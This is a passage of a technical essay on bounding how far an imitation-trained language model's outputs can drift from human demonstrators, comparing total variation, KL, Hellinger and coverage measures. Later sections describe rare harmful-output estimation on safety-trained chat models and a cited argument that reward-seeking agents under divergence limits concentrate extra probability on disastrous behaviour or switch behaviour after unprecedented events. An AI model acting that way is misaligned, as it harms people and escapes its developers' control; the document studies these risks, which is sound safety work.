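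Syed and Schapire give a similar proof in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, with the same two factors of T. The first comes from the chance of any mistake and the second from the cost of a whole episode. With e = 0.0001, the expected extra cost is at most 100 over 1,000 steps and 400 over 2,000 steps. A bound on Q(A) needs only the first factor, which gives Te.

An error rate is also a poor measure of how well a model imitates people, because people don't always do the same thing in the same situation. Syed and Schapire give the example of an expert who chooses at random between two equally good actions. An imitator that always takes the first action performs just as well, but its error rate is 50%. Language models avoid this problem because they learn probabilities, using cross-entropy loss (also called log loss). This loss also makes it possible to remove the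 first factor of T.

### A bound without the length

Foster, Block and Misra proved this in 2024, and Rohatgi and colleagues restate their result for language models. Let Π be the model class, which is the set of all distributions that the developers could get by choosing different parameter values. Assume that Π is finite and that it contains the demonstrator's distribution P. Researchers call the second assumption realizability, and the imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda study relies on it too. Training selects the model in Π with the lowest log loss on the n sequences. With probability at least 1 − δ, the selected model Q then satisfies

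H²(P, Q) ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ) / n

Here |Π| is the number of models in the class and δ is the failure probability we allow. T does not appear in the bound.

The proof treats each training sequence as a single draw from P. For any candidate Q, we calculate √(Q(x)/P(x)) for each of the n sequences and multiply the results. The average of one factor is Σ √(P(x)Q(x)), which equals 1 − H²/2. The sequences are independent, so the average of the whole product is (1 − H²/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nH²/2).

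A positive quantity rarely exceeds its average by a large factor. By Markov's inequality, the chance that one candidate's product is more than |Π|/δ times its average is at most δ/|Π|. Adding this up over all the candidates gives at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's product is at most

(|Π|/δ) × e^(−nH²/2)

P was one of the candidates, so the selected model fits the training data at least as well as P does. Its product is therefore at least 1. Combining the two facts and solving for H² gives the bound.

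Suppose ln(|Π|/δ) is 1,000 and the developers have a million sequences. Then H² is at most 0.002. Since TV is at most H, TV is at most about 0.045 for sequences of any length.

This result has three limits. First, it requires the model to use the same parameters at every position, as Transformers largely do. With separate parameters for each position, ln|Π| would be proportional to T. If each of the 1,000 positions in the example contributed 1,000 nats to ln|Π|, the bound on H² would be about 2, the maximum value of H².

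Second, n is the number of sequences, not tokens. A billion tokens make a million sequences of 1,000 tokens or 10,000 sequences of 100,000 tokens. If the log term is 1,000 in both cases, the TV bound is 0.045 for the shorter sequences and 0.45 for the longer ones. So for a fixed number of training tokens, the bound still grows with the square root of the sequence length.

Third, a log term of 1,000 is tiny for a language model. A model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters, the size of Chinchilla, has a log term of about 800 billion nats if we count every possible setting of the parameters. H would fall below 1 only with more than 1.5 trillion independent sequences, and Chinchilla's training data contained 1.4 trillion tokens in total. Better measures of the size of Π count nearly identical models as one, but Chen and colleagues note that even these are conservative for modern models. The theorem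 therefore shows how the error depends on length but gives no useful figure for a real language model.

Foster, Block and Misra also tested the prediction on control tasks. In two environments, one of them based on Atari games, the gap between the imitator's reward and the demonstrator's did not grow with episode length, and on Atari it shrank slightly. This is good evidence against T² growth in those tasks, but the experiments measured one reward in each environment, whereas TV covers every possible harm event.

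### Sequence-level KL can still grow

The proof bounds the Hellinger distance directly, without using KL. If we used KL and Pinsker's inequality instead, the bound would depend on length again.

Chen and colleagues prove this with a class of models that have a single adjustable parameter, shared across all positions. The class contains the demonstrator. Yet for any method of choosing a model from the class, there is some demonstrator for which, with probability at least one quarter,

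K ≥ T/(4n)

They attribute the growth to "missing mass", meaning outputs that the learner can't predict from the training data. Suppose one type of prompt comes up once in a million sequences. A training set of a million sequences has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it, in which case the imitator has to guess how the demonstrator would respond. If the guess diverges from the demonstrator by 1 nat per token and the response has a million tokens, this prompt alone adds 1 nat to K. Pinsker's inequality then gives a TV bound of 0.71, although the prompt can't add more than one in a million to the true TV. This is the rare-context example again, except that here the context is rare enough for the training data to miss it.

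Xu and colleagues derive an upper limit for K that also grows with length. For a class with shared parameters, the part of K that comes from having limited data is at most of order T ln(|Π|/δ)/n. Ignoring constants, we can compare the two routes to a TV bound for the million sequences and the log term of 1,000:

| Length | Hellinger route | KL and Pinsker |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.045 | 2.2 |
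| 1,000,000 | 0.045 | 22 |

Apart from a constant, the Pinsker route is worse by a factor of √T.

Xu and colleagues also argue that no learner can avoid the linear growth of K, even with shared parameters. Their proof uses a class in which every position has its own independent choice of model. They extend it to shared parameters by letting the demonstrator fall outside the learner's class, but then part of K comes from the class's poor fit rather than a lack of data. The one-parameter example is stronger evidence here because its parameter is shared across positions and the class contains the demonstrator.

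KL does not always grow in this way. Suppose the demonstrator tosses a coin with an unknown bias close to one half, and the imitator estimates the bias from n sequences of T tosses. The expected per-toss KL is about 1/(2nT), because all nT tosses inform the same estimate. Summed over T tosses, K is about 1/(2n) at any length. K grows when some contexts are too rare to learn, which doesn't happen here because the coin has only one context.

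### Why a persistent gap is not a contradiction

A persistent gap between P and Q drives TV to 1 as outputs get longer. The Foster, Block and Misra bound may seem to contradict this because it stays below 1 at every length.

The earlier result compares two fixed distributions, whereas here the training data determine Q. If a candidate differs from the demonstrator on nearly every token, longer training sequences make the difference easier to detect. Suppose the learner has to choose between the fair coin and the 51% coin. One sequence of 100 tosses is weak evidence, but one sequence of 100,000 tosses almost always identifies the right coin. The same per-toss difference that would have pushed TV toward 1 lets the learner reject the wrong coin. Any difference that remains after training must be small enough, or confined to rare enough contexts, that n sequences of that length could fail to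 reveal it.

This protection applies only to outputs of the length used in training. Suppose the imitator learns the unknown coin from 10,000 sequences of 100 tosses. K for another 100 tosses is about 0.00005 nats, so Pinsker's inequality bounds TV by 0.005. If the same imitator then generates a million tosses, its estimate of the bias stays the same, so K rises to about 0.5 nats and the TV bound to 0.5. A model that learned from short documents and then works as an agent for a month is in a similar position. Once training ends, ε is fixed again for any given kind of text.

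### When no model in the class matches the demonstrator

Realizability is hard to defend for human text. Rohatgi and colleagues mention the distribution of all text on the internet as one that a model of limited capacity may be unable to represent, a problem called misspecification. The error then has two parts. Estimation error comes from having too little data to find the best model in the class. Approximation error is the distance between that best model and the demonstrator, and more data can't reduce it.

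In the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, unlimited data would remove only the data term. Chinchilla's ε would still be 0.083, so the Pinsker bound would become vacuous after 24 tokens instead of 8.

Misspecification can also make training select the wrong model. Suppose Π contains only two models, and outputs have 1,000 tokens. Model A is the imitator from the earlier rare-context example, which loses 1 nat on every token in a context that comes up once in 1,000 outputs. Model B assigns slightly wrong probabilities on every token.

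| Model | K | H² | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: very wrong in a rare context | 1.0 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| B: slightly wrong everywhere | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

With enough data, training by log loss selects B because B has the lower K. But B's squared Hellinger distance is 200 times A's, and its TV is 500 times A's.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Training by log loss can select a model whose H² exceeds the best available by a factor proportional to T, even when all the models in the class are well behaved. The factor can be infinite if a model gives zero probability to something the demonstrator writes, because a single such output in the training data rules the model out.

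They also show that the data contain enough information to avoid this. The ρ-estimator compares pairs of candidates on whole sequences, replacing the logarithm of the likelihood ratio with a function that stays between −1 and 1. An output from the rare context then counts against A by at most 1 instead of 1,000 nats, and the method selects A. The selected model's H² is at most a constant times the lowest H² available, plus an estimation error that does not depend on T. However, the method requires searching over pairs of models for the best worst-case comparison, which is impractical for large classes.

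Practical methods can't match this in general. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that fits one position at a time can have an amplification proportional to T, however much data it has. They acknowledge a weakness in the proof, which is that the best model's H² in their example is only 2⁻ᵀ. For 100 tokens, multiplying that by 100 still gives a number far below 10⁻²⁰, which is too small to matter for safety. The direct result about log loss does not have this weakness.

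For simplified language models with fixed features and adjustable weights, no efficient algorithm can keep the amplification factor constant as T grows, under a standard cryptographic assumption. When there are only two possible tokens, extra computation can reduce the factor from T to T/k for any fixed k.

Xu and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They measure the errors of both the selected model and the best model in KL. Apart from estimation error, the selected model's K is then at most a constant times the lowest K in the class, at any length. They call the factor of T in the Hellinger analysis an artifact of the choice of metric.

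The two results are compatible because K and H² can rank models differently. In the two-model example, minimizing log loss selects the model with the lower K, so there is no amplification in KL, but that model has a much larger H² than the other.

For TV, the Hellinger result gives a bound of roughly √(T × H²_min), where H²_min is the smallest squared Hellinger distance in the class. In the example this is 1.4, which is vacuous because TV can't exceed 1. The KL result with Pinsker's inequality gives roughly √(K_min/2), where K_min is the lowest K in the class. This is 0.67, reasonably close to B's true TV of 0.50. But you can't tell from the KL result that the class contained a model with a TV of 0.001.

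Xu and colleagues prefer KL because its dependence on length is in the estimation error, which more data can reduce. That is an advantage for predicting how well log-loss training will do as measured by log loss. But more data does not remove the TV bound's dependence on length, because K_min is itself a sum over tokens. Even if training selects the best model in the class, the bound becomes vacuous once K_min reaches 2 nats.

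### Coverage and the tail of the log-ratio

Because K is an average, a few outputs with enormous log-ratios can dominate it. Chen and colleagues propose looking at the whole distribution of the log-ratio. For a number N of at least 1, they define the coverage profile as

Cov_N(P‖Q) = the probability, for x drawn from P, that P(x)/Q(x) ≥ N

This is the fraction of the demonstrator's outputs that the imitator produces at most 1/N times as often as the demonstrator does. A low value is good, despite the name.

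Coverage is useful when someone draws many answers from a model and keeps the best one. If the model is 10 times less likely than the demonstrator to write a correct proof, drawing 10 times as many proofs roughly makes up for it. If it is a billion times less likely, no realistic number of attempts will help, and a factor of a trillion is little worse in practice. KL keeps rising with that factor, but coverage at a given N does not.

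A small K guarantees good coverage, because Cov_N is at most K/(ln N − 1) whenever N exceeds e. This bound can be very loose. For model A above, K is 1, so the bound at N = 1,000 is 0.17, but the true value is 0.001 because the log-ratio is large only in the rare context.

Chen and colleagues prove that when the class contains the demonstrator, the model with the lowest log loss can have good coverage even if its K is very large. Their bound has no explicit dependence on T, and part of it shrinks as N grows. The proof works because each output with a ratio above N raises the candidate's log loss by at least ln N relative to the demonstrator's. If such outputs were common, they would appear in the training data, and the candidate would have a higher log loss than the demonstrator's own distribution.

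This result assumes that training finds the model with the lowest loss. In practice, developers adjust the parameters in small steps, and the basic method is stochastic gradient descent. For the simplified models with fixed features, Chen and colleagues show that the coverage of a model trained this way can get worse in proportion to T. Some prompts produce updates that grow with the length of the response, so the steps must be small to keep training stable, and the model then learns too slowly from other prompts. Rescaling each update by its size removes the dependence on length.

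Good coverage is weak evidence that an imitator is safe, because coverage measures how much of the demonstrator's behavior the imitator fails to reproduce, and the safety argument is about the behavior it adds. Suppose an imitator copies the demonstrator half the time and otherwise does something harmful that the demonstrator never does. The demonstrator then gives each of its outputs exactly twice the probability that the imitator does, so Cov_N is zero for every N above 2, but the imitator does harm 50% of the time.

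Coverage is still useful for finding out why K grows. Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task at three sequence lengths. They measured both K and coverage against the distribution of the training data, a measurement that is impossible for human text. By the end of training, K was proportional to length, but coverage was about the same for all three lengths. The growth in K therefore did not mean that the models missed a larger share of the correct answers at longer lengths.

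They also found that K fell steadily during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. When a model had only a few attempts at each problem, K and coverage predicted its success about equally well, but with many attempts coverage predicted it better. The saved version of the model with the lowest K was therefore not the best one, and a tournament between saved versions picked one that solved more problems.

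## Where total variation is the right measure: frequent and bounded harm

Total variation distance suits harms that are fairly common and limited in size. Suppose a company uses an imitator to answer customer emails. Each bad reply does at most a fixed amount of harm, and the company can tolerate one or two extra bad replies in a hundred. It can't list in advance every way a reply might be bad. The largest possible increase in expected harm per reply is then exactly the total variation distance multiplied by that fixed amount.

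### The worst harm function

We give every output x a harm score h(x) between 0 and 1. The imitator's expected harm then exceeds the demonstrator's by

Σ h(x) [Q(x) − P(x)]

As with a harm event, the sum is largest when h(x) is 1 wherever the imitator is more likely than the demonstrator to write x, and 0 everywhere else. It then equals TV(P, Q). Scores between 0 and 1 can't make the sum larger, because they leave out part of a positive term or include part of a negative one.

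In the two-token email example, the imitator writes "soon." and "never." more often than the demonstrator does. If those two replies have a harm of 1 and the others have none, expected harm rises from 0.22 to 0.37, an increase equal to the total variation, 0.15. A more natural scale might give "never." a harm of 1, "never sorry" 0.5, "soon." 0.3 and "tomorrow." 0. Expected harm then rises from 0.12 to 0.21, an increase of only 0.09. But without knowing the scale, we can't guarantee that the increase will be less than 0.15.

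If harm is an amount of money between 0 and R, expected harm can increase by at most R × TV. With refunds of at most $50 and a TV of 0.02, the imitator costs at most $1 more per reply on average. If refunds have no upper limit, TV doesn't bound the expected cost, because the 2% of replies that differ could be arbitrarily expensive.

The tolerated rate matters because TV limits the absolute increase in the rate of harm, whatever the starting rate. With a TV of 0.01, a fault in 5% of the demonstrator's replies can rise to 6%, which may be acceptable. But a disaster that the demonstrator causes once in a billion outputs can rise to about 1%, so rare catastrophes need a different measure.

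### Truncated sampling makes the forward KL infinite

TV also has a practical advantage over forward KL, because top-k sampling can make forward KL infinite while hardly changing TV. Developers remove unlikely tokens because the softmax function, the last step of a language model, gives every token in the vocabulary some probability. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) notes that this includes tokens that would be nonsense in context. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) defines both top-k and another common method, top-p or nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

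The table applies top-k sampling with k = 2 to the first word of the email example.

| | tomorrow | soon | never | TV from demonstrator | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | | |
| Imitator, all words | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.0227 |
| Imitator, top 2 | 0.706 | 0.294 | 0 | 0.1 | infinite |

In this example, the total variation after truncation is exactly 0.1. If "never" is the harmful reply, the imitator with infinite KL divergence is the safer one, because truncation stops it from giving that reply. The reverse KL divergence is finite, at 0.119 nats, but we can't measure it against human writers.

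Truncation will nearly always have this effect on human text. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) prove that a probability threshold can guarantee that the model draws only tokens that the true distribution allows. They also point out that a threshold necessarily discards some allowed tokens.

The simplest way to get a finite forward KL, according to *Sparse Text Generation* (2020), is to add a small constant to every probability and rescale. For the truncated imitator in the table, a constant of 0.001 gives 0.38 nats, and one millionth gives 1.07. The result depends mostly on the constant, and it describes a modified model that nobody uses. Price and colleagues also object that such methods have no uniform guarantee of accuracy.

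Forward KL can also be lower for the more dangerous of two imitators. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) discusses a driver who passes an obstacle on the left or the right, each half the time. Suppose one learner always goes left, while another goes left 5% of the time, goes right 5% of the time and hits the obstacle the other 90%. The forward KL is infinite for the first learner and only 2.3 nats for the second. TV ranks them correctly, at 0.5 for the first and 0.9 for the second. Ke and colleagues recommend reverse KL for such cases. It is ln 2 for the safe learner and infinite for the one that crashes.

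The TV between a model and its truncated version is finite but can be close to 1. It equals the probability that the full model writes at least one excluded token. If the excluded tokens have a total probability of 5% at every step, the TV reaches 0.994 after 100 tokens. A TV bound for the full model therefore doesn't carry over to the truncated model unless outputs are short or the excluded tokens are very rare.

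### Costs that add up over tokens

Some harms grow with the length of the output. Suppose an agent that controls a building's heating writes one token a minute and can waste up to one unit of fuel each minute. Over T minutes, it can waste anywhere from 0 to T units.

The waste in minute t depends on the first t tokens. The imitator's expected waste in that minute can therefore exceed the demonstrator's by at most the TV between their first t tokens. If the per-token KL is ε at every position, these tokens have a total KL of tε, and Pinsker's inequality bounds their TV by √(tε/2). Adding up the minutes gives, for large T,

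extra waste ≤ Σ_t √(tε/2) ≈ (2/3) T^(3/2) √(ε/2)

The sum of the square roots of the integers from 1 to T is close to the integral of √t from 0 to T, which is (2/3)T^(3/2). Li and colleagues' Pinsker-marginal bound grows as T^(3/2) for the same reason.

With ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, the extra waste is at most 149 units, compared with the trivial bound of T, or 1,000 units. The formula reaches the trivial bound at T = 4.5/ε, which is 45,000 minutes here and more than twice the vacuous length of 2/ε.

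Beyond the vacuous length, we can tighten the bound by capping each minute's increase at 1. The bound is then T − 2/(3ε), which is always less than T. It is still weak, because at 45,000 minutes it allows extra waste of 85% of the maximum.

The factor of 2/3 also depends on the KL being spread evenly across tokens. If it all comes from the first token, the imitator can differ by √(Tε/2) in every minute, and the bound rises from 149 to 224 units.

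The bound is much looser when mistakes are quickly corrected than when they last. Suppose the demonstrator never opens a certain valve, while the imitator, producing one token per minute, opens it with probability 0.0001 at each token. The forward KL is then about 0.0001 nats per token, and over 1,000 minutes the bound allows about 150 units of waste. If an open valve wastes one unit a minute until the end, the imitator wastes about 48 units on average, a third of the bound. If someone closes the valve after a minute, the average is 0.1 units, and the bound is about 1,500 times too high. The distance between sequences is the same in both cases, so a bound based on it has to be large enough to cover the lasting mistake.

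### When the demonstrator rarely does harm

The bound P(A) + √(K/2) adds the same amount whether the demonstrator does harm in half its outputs or in one in 10,000. This wastes information, because a difference of one percentage point is much easier to detect when the event is rare, as the coin examples showed.

The triangular discrimination takes this into account by dividing each squared difference by the sum of the two probabilities:

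D(P, Q) = Σ [P(x) − Q(x)]² / [P(x) + Q(x)]

It is about 0.0002 for the fair coin and the 51% coin, but about 0.01 for a coin that never lands heads and one that does so 1% of the time, although both pairs have the same TV. Foster and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient First-Order Contextual Bandits*, use it to study a learner who predicts the loss of each available action and picks the action with the lowest prediction. If the best policy has an expected loss of L*, the learner's extra loss is at most

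8√(L*D) + 17D

where D is the average triangular discrimination between the true and predicted losses. When L* is near zero, the first term nearly vanishes, and the extra loss is proportional to D instead of its square root.

Foster and Krishnamurthy prove that a learner can lose this advantage if it fits its predictions by least squares, but keeps it if it fits them by log loss, as in language model training.

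*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) has a lemma that applies directly to inherited harm:

Q(A) ≤ 3P(A) + 4H²(P, Q)

H² is never more than K, so we can replace it with K. To prove the lemma, we merge all outputs into "harmful" and "harmless". Merging can't increase H², so (√Q(A) − √P(A))² is at most H². Solving for Q(A) gives a bound that is tighter than the lemma:

Q(A) ≤ (√P(A) + H)²

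The company in the earlier example has staff who leak private data in one reply out of 10,000, and it would accept two in 10,000. The table shows how small the KL must be to guarantee that the rate stays within that limit. The last row comes from calculating the KL between the two leak rates directly, so no bound based on K alone could guarantee the same limit at a larger KL.

| Method | Largest K | Largest ε for 200-token replies |
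|---|---|---|
| Pinsker: P(A) + √(K/2) | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Hellinger: (√P(A) + √K)² | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Best possible | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The Hellinger form allows about 860 times as much KL as Pinsker's inequality. The lemma with constants 3 and 4 can't help this company, because its bound is at least three leaks in 10,000 even when P and Q are identical.

This improvement is still far too small for imitators of human text, because the estimated ε of 0.063 for a trillion-parameter model is about 700,000 times the limit in the second row. The Hellinger form is more useful with the Foster, Block and Misra result, which bounds H² directly. In the earlier example with a million training sequences, H² was at most 0.002 at any length. If the demonstrator does harm once in 10,000 outputs, adding the TV bound of 0.045 to P(A) limits the imitator's rate of harm to about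 4.5%, and the Hellinger form lowers that limit to 0.3%.

The Hellinger form loses its advantage when harm is common. If the demonstrator does harm half the time and K is 0.0002, Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.51 on the imitator's harm rate, and the Hellinger form gives 0.52.

### Testing for a known harm

If the company can recognise a leak, it doesn't need to know how closely the imitator matches its staff in other respects. A classifier that labels each output "harmful" or "harmless" reduces P and Q to two numbers, P(A) and Q(A). The data processing inequality, which *Bayesian Design Principles for Frequentist Sequential Learning* (2023) gives in its general form, implies that this step can't increase TV, KL or squared Hellinger distance. It can shrink them, even to zero, as with the imitator that differs only in spelling.

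The company can estimate Q(A) by sampling replies from the imitator and counting the leaks. It doesn't need ε or the probability that a person would have written each reply. Longer replies take more work to generate and check, but they don't make the estimate uninformative. To compare the imitator with its staff, the company also needs P(A), which it can estimate by running the same classifier on their old emails.

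The inequality also covers classifiers that make mistakes. Suppose one catches 80% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. If the imitator's true leak rate is one percentage point above the staff's, the measured rates differ by 0.79 points. Errors like these shrink a real difference but don't create one, as long as the classifier makes them at the same rates on both sets of replies.

False alarms make the absolute rate of harm hard to measure when it is low. If one reply in 10,000 contained a leak, this classifier would raise about 125 false alarms for every leak it caught, so someone would have to check the flagged replies by hand.

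The test covers only the harms the classifier is meant to detect. An imitator that never leaks data might still insult customers. A bound on the TV between whole outputs would limit both.

### How many samples the test needs

If none of n independent samples is harmful, we can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful outputs is below about 3/n, because a higher rate would produce at least one in n samples more than 95% of the time. Measuring the rate precisely takes over a hundred times as many samples.

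| Rate of harm | Harm-free samples needed to rule out a higher rate | Samples needed to measure it to within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 38,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.8 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 380 million |

Both columns use 95% confidence. The company's case falls between the two. If it already knows that its staff leak once in 10,000 replies, it needs roughly 160,000 samples to tell that rate from one twice as high, with a 5% chance of mistaking either rate for the other.

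Tests with few samples can be very misleading. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small, safety-trained chat models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most probable token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

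Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They add a vector to the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They sample from this version and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The average of these weights, counting harmless answers as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the original model's rate of harm. With 500 samples, they can estimate rates of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples drawn directly from the original model would include no harmful answers about 95% of the time.

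Output length matters again here, because each weight is a product of one ratio per token and can vary enormously over a long answer. One of their remedies is to generate only the first few tokens with the unsafe version and the rest with the original model, which makes the later ratios exactly 1.

They checked their estimates against plain sampling with 10,000 answers per request. This is a good check for rates of one in 100 but a much weaker one for the lowest rates, because at one in 10,000 the sample contains only one harmful answer on average.

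A rate measured on one prompt may also not apply to another. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. They therefore use extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, to predict the average and worst rates on new requests from the rates on the requests they tested.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) makes similar forecasts from the prompts with the highest rates. In one experiment, the researchers estimated how often Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers contained keywords linked to dangerous substances. They drew 100 answers per prompt, or 500 for substances where few prompts had produced any keywords. If 100 answers contain no keyword, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. The researchers suggest sampling less from prompts that are unlikely to have the highest rates.

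Estimates of rare harm can be too low or too high. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), methods that search for inputs that trigger a rare output often find none and give an estimate of zero. Another method uses a statistical model of the network's activations and tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, because it treats activations that are only uncorrelated as independent. Auditors who rely on these estimates can miss real failures or spend time on harms that hardly ever happen.

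## Where KL divergence is the right measure: rare and severe harm

With a TV of 0.01, a disaster that the demonstrator causes once in a billion outputs can happen once in a hundred, which is ten million times as often. This is possible because a one-percentage-point increase in an event's probability counts the same toward TV whether the event was rare or common.

Reverse KL is much larger when a one-percentage-point increase starts from a very low probability. Raising the probability of an event from 50% to 51% can take as little as 0.0002 nats of reverse KL, but raising it from one in a billion to 1% takes at least 0.151 nats, about 750 times as much.

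In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues use this difference to argue against TV limits. They consider an agent that maximizes a reward while its developers limit its TV from a trusted policy. The reward is imperfect, and the behavior that maximizes it is bad. They prove that any action the agent takes more often than the trusted policy does is one that maximizes the reward.

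The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best policy within the TV limit gives some action more probability than the trusted policy does, even though that action doesn't maximize reward. Moving a little of that probability to a reward-maximizing action would earn more reward. The agent would stay within the limit, because taking the probability away lowers the TV by at least as much as adding it elsewhere can raise it. So the original policy wasn't the best one. With a TV limit of 0.01, the agent therefore puts all of its extra 1% of probability on the behavior the limit was meant to prevent, even if no human would ever behave that way.

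A pure imitator has no reward to maximize, and imitation training doesn't steer its errors towards disasters. So for an imitator, the theorem describes a worst case that a TV bound can't rule out. Once developers train the model to seek reward, the theorem becomes a prediction of how the model will behave.

### The rare-event bound

Write K_rev for the reverse KL between whole outputs, KL(Q‖P), and let p = P(A) and q = Q(A). Merging all outputs into "harmful" and "harmless" can't increase the KL, so

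q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] ≤ K_rev

The left side equals q ln(1/p), plus a term that is never negative, minus the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability q. That entropy is at most ln 2. Rearranging gives

Q(A) ≤ (K_rev + ln 2) / ln(1/P(A))

*Fano's inequality for random variables* proves the bound in these two steps. The ln 2 makes it loose when K_rev is small, but we can also solve the first inequality for q numerically. This gives the best bound that the reverse KL alone allows. For a disaster that the demonstrator causes once in a billion outputs:

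| K_rev (nats) | Pinsker | Rare-event formula | Exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.038 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.082 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 2.2 (so 1) | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The sharper version of Pinsker's inequality also helps more in this direction, because its factor depends on the demonstrator's rate of harm instead of the imitator's unknown rate. For a one-in-a-billion event, the factor is 20.7 instead of 2, which makes the bound about three times smaller than the ordinary Pinsker bound but still much larger than the exact solution.

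### Rarity helps only logarithmically

An imitator that always causes the disaster has a reverse KL of at least ln(1/P(A)), so the exact bound reaches 1 at that value. For a one-in-a-billion event, this happens at 20.7 nats, whereas the bound from Pinsker's inequality reaches 1 at 2 nats. The output length at which the exact bound becomes vacuous is therefore about ten times longer. The table shows these lengths in tokens for a reverse KL of 0.0001 nats per token.

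| Demonstrator's rate of harm | Bound reaches 1 | Bound reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Pinsker, harm almost never occurs | 20,000 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 69,000 | 140 |
| 1 in a million | 138,000 | 820 |
| 1 in a billion | 207,000 | 1,500 |
| 1 in a billion billion | 414,000 | 3,600 |

The gain is much larger if we want to keep the imitator's rate below 1%, because the allowed KL no longer shrinks with the square of the target rate. But making the disaster another billion times rarer only doubles the output length at which the bound becomes vacuous, and multiplies the length at which it can still guarantee a rate below 1% by 2.4.

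Nobody has measured the reverse KL for imitators of human text. If it equaled the forward estimate of 0.063 nats per token for a trillion-parameter model, the bound would reach 1% after two or three tokens and 100% after about 330 instead of 32.

The dependence is logarithmic because KL averages the log of the probability ratio, so even a huge ratio adds little if few outputs have it. In the worst case for K_rev = 1, the imitator causes the disaster in 5.9% of its outputs. It is about 59 million times more likely than the demonstrator to produce those outputs. The natural logarithm of 59 million is 17.9, so they contribute 5.9% of 17.9, or about 1 nat, to the KL divergence.

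Stricter measures give tighter bounds on rare harm. The χ²-divergence, Σ Q(x)²/P(x) − 1, averages the ratio Q(x)/P(x) instead of its logarithm. *Fano's inequality for random variables* gives the corresponding bound, Q(A) ≤ P(A) + √(P(A)χ²). With χ² = 1, the probability of a disaster can rise from one in a billion to about 3 in 100,000.

A limit on the largest ratio is stricter still. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) uses one to compare a model with a "safe" model that never saw a certain copyrighted work. If no output is more than eᵏ times as likely under Q as under P, then

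Q(A) ≤ eᵏ P(A)

for every event A. With k = 1, one in a billion becomes at most 2.7 in a billion. The paper proves a similar bound for ordinary KL, but only when the log-ratio is nearly always close to its average. The bound then includes an extra term for the probability that it isn't. If that probability is one in a million, it is already a thousand times larger than the risk we wanted to preserve.

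A ratio limit has to hold for every output, including those that almost never occur, and it still weakens as outputs get longer. If each token's log-ratio can be as high as 0.001, the limit for a whole output of T tokens is k = 0.001T. The bound on the probability of a one-in-a-billion event then reaches 1 at about 20,700 tokens.

### Training reduces the other direction

The rare-event bound requires a small reverse KL, but imitation training reduces the forward KL. If the demonstrator never causes A, merging outputs into two groups gives ln[1/(1 − Q(A))] ≤ K, where K is the forward KL. So

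Q(A) ≤ 1 − e^(−K)

For small K, this bound is approximately K. At K = 0.001, 0.1 and 1, it is 0.001, 0.095 and 0.63. The values are almost the same for a one-in-a-billion event, so with forward KL, making the event even rarer barely lowers the bound. The bound is much tighter than Pinsker's at small K, but guaranteeing that the imitator's rate stays below 1% requires a forward KL of about 0.01 nats, whereas a reverse KL of 0.151 nats would be enough.

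If the reverse KL is finite, any event that is impossible under the demonstrator is also impossible under the model. But a standard language model's reverse KL is infinite if there is any text a person would never write, unless truncated sampling happens to exclude all such text.

The agent also need not be close to the demonstrator, even though the penalty in reward training keeps KL(agent‖imitator) small and imitation training made KL(demonstrator‖imitator) small. Cohen and colleagues show that this is possible because KL has no triangle inequality.

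Suppose the demonstrator never sends a certain threatening email, while the imitator and the agent each send it 1% of the time. KL(agent‖imitator) is zero and KL(demonstrator‖imitator) is 0.01 nats, so both quantities the developers tried to keep small are small. But KL(agent‖demonstrator), the one that matters for safety, is infinite. Unlike KL, TV satisfies the triangle inequality, so TV bounds can be added along such a chain, although they are weak for rare events.

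### Why a careful imitator leaves room for disaster

Cohen and colleagues argue that better imitation wouldn't fully solve this problem, because in new situations even an ideal imitator can't rule out everything that people never do. They analyze a Bayesian imitator that considers every computable model of the demonstrator and gives more weight to models with shorter programs.

Adding a little code to any of these models produces one that behaves as before until some event that has never happened, and then maximizes reward. The new model makes the same predictions about everything so far, so past data can't count against it. If the change takes 30 bits of code, the imitator assigns a probability of at least about one in a billion to the demonstrator switching in this way. An agent that always switches therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most 30 ln 2, or 20.8 nats.

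More training data helps only by making the remaining unprecedented events harder to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

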